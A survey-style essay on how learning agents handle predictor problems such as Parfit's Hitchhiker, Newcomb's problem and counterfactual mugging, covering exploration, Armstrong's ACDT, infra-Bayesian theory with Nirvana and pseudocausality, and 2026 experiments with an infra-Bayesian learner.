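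He admits that forced exploration would fix a weakness in AIXI. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from a particular sequence of actions leads to hell, it follows that sequence forever.

Demski replied under *Musings on Exploration* that an agent wouldn't remove the step if it could see that the step was useful. Without a chicken rule, an agent that reasons by proof may be unable to judge the actions it doesn't take. The rule may also have no downside, since the agent can benefit from having it without ever taking the odd action. He compared the choice to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because what the agent would do if it found a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds none. He thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could start with such a rule and later decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge.

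The disagreement depends on where the agent's expectations come from. AIXI models the outcomes of every action, including those it never takes, so a forced trial looks like a pure loss to it. An agent that conditions on its own choices has no reliable expectations for actions it has ruled out, so without forced trials it would have no basis for comparing them.

Demski also reported that Löb's theorem fails if "at least 95 percent likely" replaces "provable", so results about agents that rely on proofs may not carry over to exploration. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies more generally when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, but Stuart Armstrong had noted that probabilistic reasoners don't face this obstacle. The paper sketches positive results for several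 kinds of updateless agent that maximise expected utility. A forced trial departs from maximising expected utility, so it would need a separate justification.

### Learning from other agents' trials

If a trial may be fatal, an agent could learn from the trials of others instead. One reader of Appel's essay suggested that an agent built on a logical inductor learns mostly from similar but simpler agents. An agent with an enormous brain can simulate one with a somewhat smaller brain choosing between the five and the ten. Each agent runs some risk of exploring disastrously, but few do. Appel answered that the standard design still makes every agent explore without end, so the extra evidence doesn't reduce the danger, though it would help an agent that was allowed to stop exploring. A traveller who could work out what had happened to simpler travellers would learn that those who refuse to pay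 die in the desert, without having to refuse himself, provided the driver treated him as he had treated them.

Appel favours *delegation*, in which the agent asks a human to choose when it suspects a trap. He expects this to matter mostly early on, because an agent that understands the world can usually find safer evidence. For example, it can learn about nuclear weapons from small tests without firing the whole arsenal. A reader was less optimistic, because some hypotheses predict everything correctly until a critical moment, so earlier evidence can't rule them out. The agent would have to delegate at that moment.

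The same reader argued that what counts as a trap depends on how one describes uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 70 percent and to hell otherwise, while another gives even odds. The first is simply the better gamble. But if we treat each possible outcome as a separate world, the agent faces a trap, because it can't find out which world it is in without risking hell. The reader concluded that no agent can be almost sure of surviving every trap, and that designers should aim for one that chooses well given what people currently believe.

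Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by deferring to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it defers falls to zero over time. They prove that in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor, again provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and a troll who watches for exploration could blow up the bridge whenever Mentee asks for help.

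An earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy applies to environments with finitely many states. Her agent takes an action in a state only after seeing a mentor take it there. Its total loss compared with the best policy is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. A traveller who learned this way from someone who always pays would never risk being left in the desert, but he would also never discover a free ride.

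## Learning that one is being predicted

A traveller without a mentor can still learn that he is being predicted, if he can connect his nights in the desert with what he would have done in town. Suppose he uses Leong's repair, in which a formula applied to the round number makes him plan to refuse to pay in about one round in ten. In the first 20 rounds he plans to refuse twice, and a driver who predicts perfectly leaves him behind in exactly those two rounds. If the driver instead stopped at random with probability 0.9, the probability of this pattern would be 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 1 in 670. After 50 rounds with five planned refusals, it would be about 1 in 11 million.

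The agent can therefore get overwhelming evidence that the driver responds to its plans, even if it never refuses to pay in town. To use this evidence, it has to remember its plan for each round, including plans it never got to carry out, and consider the hypothesis that the lift depends on the plan. It also has to vary its plans. An agent that always plans to pay gets a lift every day, so it can't tell this driver from one who takes everyone.

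### What an evidential reasoner can infer

Leong thought that some agents could make this connection and others couldn't, at least not directly. An agent that follows evidential decision theory could work out, even from its visits to town alone, that someone is probably predicting it. It knows that its rule gives "refuse" in one round out of ten, so if the driver ignored its plans, it would refuse on about one visit in ten. The probability of paying on 44 visits in a row would then be below 1 percent. An agent that has paid on 44 visits in a row therefore has good reason to think that something keeps it out of town in the rounds when its rule gives "refuse".

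Leong contrasts this with AIXI, the idealised Bayesian agent, which models itself as separate from the world. Each of its hypotheses is a program that receives AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. No program receives AIXI's policy, so none can directly represent the driver reacting to what AIXI would do in town. Leong expected AIXI to notice something odd and perhaps settle on a spurious link.

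For an agent like AIXI that followed Leong's exploration rule, such a link is easy to construct. A program that computes the same formula and withholds the lift whenever the result is "refuse" fits every round so far. The agent would conclude that the driver follows a fixed schedule. If the formula gives "refuse" for round 40, the agent would expect no lift then, whatever it planned. If it then dropped the rule and planned to pay every time, the driver would offer a lift in round 40, and the agent would have to look for a more complicated program. This problem would not arise if committing itself in the desert counted as an action, because the programs receive the agent's actions as input.

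An agent can understand that the driver predicts its choice and still not pay. An evidential reasoner would refuse once in town if it thought refusing was cheaper, so a driver who predicts accurately leaves it in the desert. An agent that had been paying out of habit could stop getting lifts if it started to reason this way.

### Learning which arrows to draw

Stuart Armstrong's *ACDT* (2020) describes an agent that chooses as a causal agent does but can learn a different causal graph. A causal agent evaluates a decision by cutting every arrow that leads into it. Armstrong's agent makes the same cuts, then considers possible arrows from the decision to every other part of the graph. It keeps the graph that gives the best predictions and chooses the action with the best consequences in that graph. Armstrong takes no position on whether an added arrow represents a predictor or influence backwards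 in time. He thinks adding these arrows is no more arbitrary than cutting the others.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box a few times and both boxes a few times. The million appears only when it takes one box. A graph with an arrow from the agent's choice to the prediction therefore gives more accurate forecasts than a graph without that arrow, and the agent then takes one box.

Armstrong's agent can also learn that an arrow doesn't belong in its model. In XOR blackmail, a truthful predictor writes to a homeowner to demand $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: her house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. An evidential agent pays, because people who get the letter and pay have no termites. Armstrong's agent may need many letters, but it eventually learns that an arrow from its choice to the termites doesn't make its predictions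 more accurate, while an arrow from its choice to the sending of the letter does, and it then refuses to pay.

Armstrong draws a graph of Parfit's Hitchhiker with an arrow from the choice in town to the driver's prediction, and says that the agent will learn this graph and pay. He doesn't say what data it would learn from. Suppose the agent keeps a table with one row per round, recording whether it got a lift and what it chose in town. When the driver leaves it in the desert, it makes no choice, so that entry is blank. Every row that contains a choice therefore also records a lift, so the agent can't learn from the table whether the lift depends on the choice.

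The problem remains if the driver sometimes errs. He then occasionally brings someone to town who will refuse to pay, so the table contains both payments and refusals, but each still follows a lift.

Armstrong finds a similar gap in *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent makes no decision on heads, so there is none to draw an arrow from. Armstrong suggests drawing the arrows from the agent's policy instead. A policy has a value in every round, so the same change fills the blanks in the hitchhiker's table and lets the agent make the 20-round comparison. But the agent must know its own policy and try different ones, which makes this a form of policy exploration.

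The agent could also watch other travellers. Armstrong points out that the agent doesn't start out assuming that similar agents are evidence about itself, so it would have to learn this first. It also can't tell what a traveller who stays in the desert would have done in town, unless it has seen how he treats other creditors.

A designer can speed up learning by choosing which graphs the agent initially considers likely. For example, the agent could start out expecting the extra arrow whenever it sees evidence that would convince a human that an accurate predictor is present. If it were told that the driver is a famous reader of faces, it might pay from the first round. It would then do well without any trials, but only because its designer had already given it the important belief.

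One reader of Armstrong's essay found it easier to doubt a decision theory than causality, and suggested an agent that tries several decision theories and keeps the one with the best results. Such an agent would learn to pay the driver if it chose a theory before the driver examined it and kept to that theory in town. Since each theory supplies a policy, the agent would then be exploring policies too.

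### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian theory starts from a more general problem. An ordinary Bayesian learner has strong guarantees only if one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly, and an agent that is itself part of the world can hardly meet this condition. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Kosoy explained that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself. A driver who simulates the traveller makes the problem harder, because the traveller would need a model of someone whose mind contains a model of him.

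A reader of an introduction to the theory objected that the argument about size isn't strict, because some programs print their own complete text and an agent could store a compressed description of a world that includes itself. Self-knowledge is therefore possible in principle, but this gives little reason to expect that a traveller's hypotheses will include a complete description of the driver.

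An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It is a set of environments that share some property, with no probabilities for which of them is the real one. For example, a hypothesis could include every environment in which the driver takes only people who will pay, whatever the police do to those who refuse. The agent judges each policy by the environment in the set where that policy does worst, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The imagined opponent who picks the environment is called Murphy. If the real world has the property, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as this worst case.

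If a hypothesis allows any police penalty between 0 and 500 for refusing, this caution makes the agent treat refusing as worth −500, so it pays. It doesn't believe that the police will come, but it acts like the traveller who falsely believes they will, and it may never find out whether they would.

### Nirvana

The environments in these sets respond to actions, as AIXI's do, but the driver responds to a policy. The theory therefore uses a separate environment for each policy that the driver might have foreseen. In one, he has foreseen that the agent would pay, and in another that it would refuse. If the agent does something he did not foresee, it goes to *Nirvana*, an imaginary outcome with a very high reward. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so he avoids any that would give it a good chance of Nirvana. If the reward is high enough, this leaves only the environment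 in which the driver was right.

With a driver who is right 99 percent of the time, and *N* as the reward for Nirvana, the expected rewards for one round are:

| | The driver has foreseen payment | The driver has foreseen refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | −109 | −990 + 0.01*N* |
| The agent would refuse | −10 + 0.99*N* | −990 |

If *N* is infinite, the worst case for paying is −109 and the worst case for refusing is −990. The agent pays, and its estimate of each policy is exactly right.

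If *N*, the reward for Nirvana, is only the best ordinary reward, which is 0 here, the worst case is −990 for both policies, and the agent is indifferent. Murphy can assume that the driver has wrongly predicted that a paying agent won't pay, because the agent would reach town and expose the mistake only one time in a hundred. For Murphy to drop this assumption in a single round, *N* would have to be at least 88,100.

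Appel found the same weakness with other numbers. He assigned a utility of 0 to death in the desert, 0.4 to reaching town and paying, and 0.5 to reaching town without paying. With Nirvana at 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing. With Nirvana at 1, they are 0.01 and 0.005. The agent still pays, but Appel took the small gap as a sign that it wasn't reasoning properly, and thought that small changes to the problem could make it choose wrongly.

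*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a technical account of the theory, uses infinite Nirvana because it can represent more problems. The finite version, which gives the maximum ordinary reward in every later round, is mathematically simpler and fits better with the theory of learning. But it works only if the situation in which the agent could expose a wrong prediction isn't too improbable or too far in the future.

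### Paying after arrival

An agent that decided in the desert to pay might change its mind in town, as the evidential agent does. The infra-Bayesian rule for updating on an observation prevents this. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds their value, as a constant, to the value of what can still happen.

In Appel's direct treatment of the hitchhiker, the agent has one probability distribution over outcomes for each policy and doesn't need Nirvana. With the running example's rewards, a policy of paying leads to the desert 1 percent of the time, which contributes −10, and to a paid lift 99 percent of the time, which contributes −99, for a total of −109. A policy of refusing has a constant of −990 for the desert, and the free ride adds 0. An agent already in town still compares −109 with −990, so it pays. Appel describes its reasoning roughly as "if I don't pay, I'm probably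 not in this situation in the first place".

This also works for a perfect driver, where the comparison is between −100 and −1,000. More generally, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that an agent given the right description of a single policy-dependent problem makes the same choices as an updateless agent. Extending this result to an agent that learns the description from experience is hard, because the learning theory works with sets of environments.

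### Pseudocausality and the perfect driver

If the driver is perfect, he never brings to town an agent he expects to refuse to pay. The 0.01 in the table becomes 0, and no reward for Nirvana, however large, can make up for having no chance of reaching it. Murphy can suppose that the driver has misjudged an agent who would pay. That agent then spends the night in the desert and never gets to show that the driver was wrong. Paying and refusing both have a worst case of −1,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer paying.

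Parfit's Hitchhiker with a perfect driver violates *pseudocausality*, which requires that outcomes not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. If a second policy would act the same way as the first in every experience the first can produce, pseudocausality requires the second policy to produce those experiences with the same probabilities. An agent that refuses to pay experiences only nights in the desert. An agent that pays would act the same way on those nights, because there is no choice to make, but it never experiences them because the driver gives it a lift.

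A reader asked Appel whether this meant the theory could not handle the hitchhiker with a perfect driver. Appel answered that the theory can still represent the problem directly, with one distribution per policy, but not as a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana added. That second representation works with infinite Nirvana if there is any chance of reaching the situation where the driver is wrong, but with finite Nirvana the chance has to be substantial.

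Perfect prediction is harmless in many other problems. Suppose a perfect blackmailer threatens only people who will pay. If he did misjudge an agent that would refuse, he would threaten it, and it could prove him wrong by refusing. By refusing, the agent accepts a worse result in a bad situation so that the situation won't arise. The hitchhiker has to accept a worse result in a good situation, by paying after he is rescued, so that the situation can arise. If the driver wrongly predicts that he won't pay, he isn't rescued and can't prove the driver wrong. An agent with stuck exploration can't test refusal for the same reason.

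*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* includes two ways around the problem. The first is a form of exploration in which the agent forms an intention and a coin occasionally reverses its action. The driver foresees how the coin will land. Suppose he wrongly believes that the agent intends to refuse. When the coin is going to reverse the action, he expects the agent to pay and takes it to town. There the agent finds that it intends to pay, which contradicts his belief, and it goes to Nirvana. Murphy therefore has to let the driver judge the agent correctly. If the coin reverses the action in a share ε of rounds, an agent that intends to pay averages −100 − 900ε, the same as under Leong's repair.

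The second way is to allow probabilities that are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If the reward for Nirvana is infinite, even a probability this small is enough to deter Murphy. Kosoy has conceded that both variants might be contrived.

The theory also limits how far ahead the driver may look. He may ask whether the agent would pay on each of its next hundred trips, but he may not require it to pay forever, because then a change in its plans for the extremely distant future would affect what he does today.

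### What many rounds add

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* presents a version of the theory without Nirvana, designed for repeated problems. When the agent does something the predictor didn't foresee, that course of events is a contradiction and its probability disappears. Outcomes count as losses between 0 and 1, so the missing probability contributes no loss. In the hitchhiker game, the loss is the reward divided by −1,000, which gives 1 for the desert, 0.1 for a paid lift and 0 for a free ride.

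Suppose the driver is right 99 percent of the time and Murphy supposes in every round that he has foreseen a refusal. An agent that would pay survives each round without a contradiction 99 percent of the time. Over *n* rounds, only 0.99ⁿ of the probability is left, so the supposition becomes less and less useful to Murphy. He can also mix rounds with right and wrong predictions. Allowing for this, the average rewards the agent can count on are approximately:

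| Number of rounds | Always pay | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −990 | −990 |
| 2 | −980 | −990 |
| 100 | −369 | −990 |
| 1,000 | −109 | −990 |

After one round the agent is indifferent, as it was with finite Nirvana. Over two rounds it slightly prefers to pay, and over a thousand rounds its estimate for paying reaches the true average. With a perfect driver, the nights in the desert never lose any probability, so both columns stay at −1,000 however many rounds there are.

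The same thing happens with two transparent boxes. A perfect predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Murphy can suppose that the agent would take both, which leaves the box empty, so the agent never gets to show otherwise. The agent is guaranteed only the $1,000 in the other box, whatever it would do with a full one, so the theory doesn't distinguish a policy that wins the million every time from one that never does. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent learns the right policy given enough rounds.

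A theorem generalises this to all pseudocausal repeated problems. In these problems, an agent that does as well as possible against Murphy also does as well as possible in the problem itself, in the limit as it cares more and more about later rounds. The theorem uses a slightly weaker definition of pseudocausality than the test above, but Parfit's Hitchhiker with a perfect driver satisfies neither.

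Kosoy presented a simplified version of the theory in 2025 and called it *disambiguative decision theory*. She calls the weaker condition *stability*. In any stable problem, her theory recommends the same policies as functional decision theory if the agent faces the problem often enough. Nearly unstable problems require more repetitions, as the table shows for a driver who rarely errs.

### Whether the agent really learns it

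Kosoy argues that causal and evidential decision theory are too simple to settle these puzzles because both assume that the agent already knows how the world works. She prefers to ask what a learner would do facing the problem repeatedly. She points out that almost any reasonable learner comes to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This holds if the contents of the box depend on the action the agent actually takes. Bell and colleagues' predictor reads only the agent's probabilities, and learners that estimate the value of each action end up taking both boxes when they face it.

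Ordinary learners also fail in counterfactual mugging, because paying on tails never brings a reward in that round. Kosoy says that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in repeated problems of this kind if the problems are pseudocausal.

This guarantee requires the agent's set of hypotheses to include the right one and to be *learnable*, meaning that a patient enough agent can follow a single policy that does almost as well under each hypothesis as the best policy for that hypothesis. Learnability excludes problems in which one mistake does lasting damage, such as Yudkowsky's deadly version of the hitchhiker. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its treatment of the classic puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

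The guarantee also sets a standard for learners without explaining how to build one. Kosoy remarked that it would be easy to build a learner from Exp3, an algorithm for choosing among options when an opponent may control the rewards, but such a learner would try out policies blindly. She wants one that exploits regularities in its environment, and when she wrote, nobody had proposed an efficient algorithm for problems as general as counterfactual mugging. The hitchhiker has only two policies to compare, so a blind search is enough.

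One critic thought that the theory contributes nothing to solving Newcomb's problem, because its user decides in advance that wrong predictions are impossible and gives them infinite reward so that the worst-case rule excludes them. On this view, it would be simpler to exclude them by hand, and the failure with transparent boxes shows that the method only reproduces its user's assumptions.

Kosoy replied that Nirvana is optional, since the version with disappearing probability doesn't need it. This doesn't fully answer the critic, because making a contradiction's probability disappear is a way of crossing it out. Her more important reply was that the theory is about learning. The driver's accuracy is built into one hypothesis, but the agent can also hold others, such as one in which the driver takes everyone, and can learn from its rewards which one to act on. The critic is right that the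 agent doesn't invent the idea of a predictor, but neither does Armstrong's agent, since its designer decides which arrows it may consider.

Kosoy leaned towards the view that we shouldn't expect a learner to succeed with the perfect driver. A learner that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to drop that hypothesis, and it can't also keep following the policy that the hypothesis recommends for the impossible case. She suspected it could be proved that no learner can do both. The critic thought learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulty.

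Kosoy's argument fits the refuser better than the payer, because a refuser should never reach town, whereas a payer gets there every day. An agent that tries out whole policies with a perfect driver soon learns that paying is better. The difficulty is therefore specific to a learner that models the world as environments that respond only to actions.

Kosoy later corrected part of her answer. She had developed a variant of the theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, partly to describe agents within the physical world. An agent following it would take one box in a simple repeated version of the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, but would still differ from an updateless agent in stranger cases. Suppose the agent always sees a red light, and the predictor fills a box depending on what the agent would do if it saw a green one. An updateless agent that somehow saw green would follow its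 original policy, while a physicalist agent might conclude that all its assumptions about the world were wrong and take both boxes. At that time, nobody had worked out how physicalist agents learn.

### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores each hypothesis as a finite list of its extreme cases, which is enough to calculate every worst case. It compares candidate policies, including random ones, and follows the best. When there is no uncertainty beyond ordinary probabilities, it should behave exactly like a Bayesian learner, and its results matched a Bayesian learner's in four simple tests.

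In their Newcomb experiment, they varied the predictor's accuracy *q* from 0.5 to 1, and taking one box became the better policy above 0.55. That threshold follows from the payoffs. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. An agent that takes one box with probability *p* gets on average

10 × [*p*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *q*)] + (1 − *p*)

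The first part is the expected value of the opaque box, and the second is the dollar the agent collects when it takes both boxes. Increasing *p* raises the first part by 10(2*q* − 1) times the increase and lowers the second by the increase itself. The two effects cancel at a threshold of *q* = 0.55, where every policy averages $5.50. The best possible average is $6 if the predictor guesses at random and $10 if it is perfect. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent earned the best possible reward both above and below the threshold.

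The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting, as Aryal and colleagues write. They report that the same approach finds the best policies, some of which require randomising, in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

Their agent does learn in another experiment, which has no predictor. It chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but it doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, but it guards against the possibility.

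When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered the large loss in 4 percent of runs, the same as a Bayesian agent that knew the true share. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1 percent of worlds were risky suffered it in 65 percent of runs. But when 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall of 39.6 compared with the best choice, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. A traveller who keeps paying because the police might come accepts the same kind of cost.

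The implementation handles only problems without states, in which every round offers the same choice, so it hasn't been tested on the hitchhiker game, in which the agent first has to get to town. The agent could solve a version of that game flattened into a table of payoffs for each combination of prediction and commitment, as it did with Newcomb's problem. But the table would already contain the reward for refusing to pay after a lift, which an agent facing a perfect driver never observes. Aryal and colleagues plan to extend the agent to decisions with several steps and have started some of that work.
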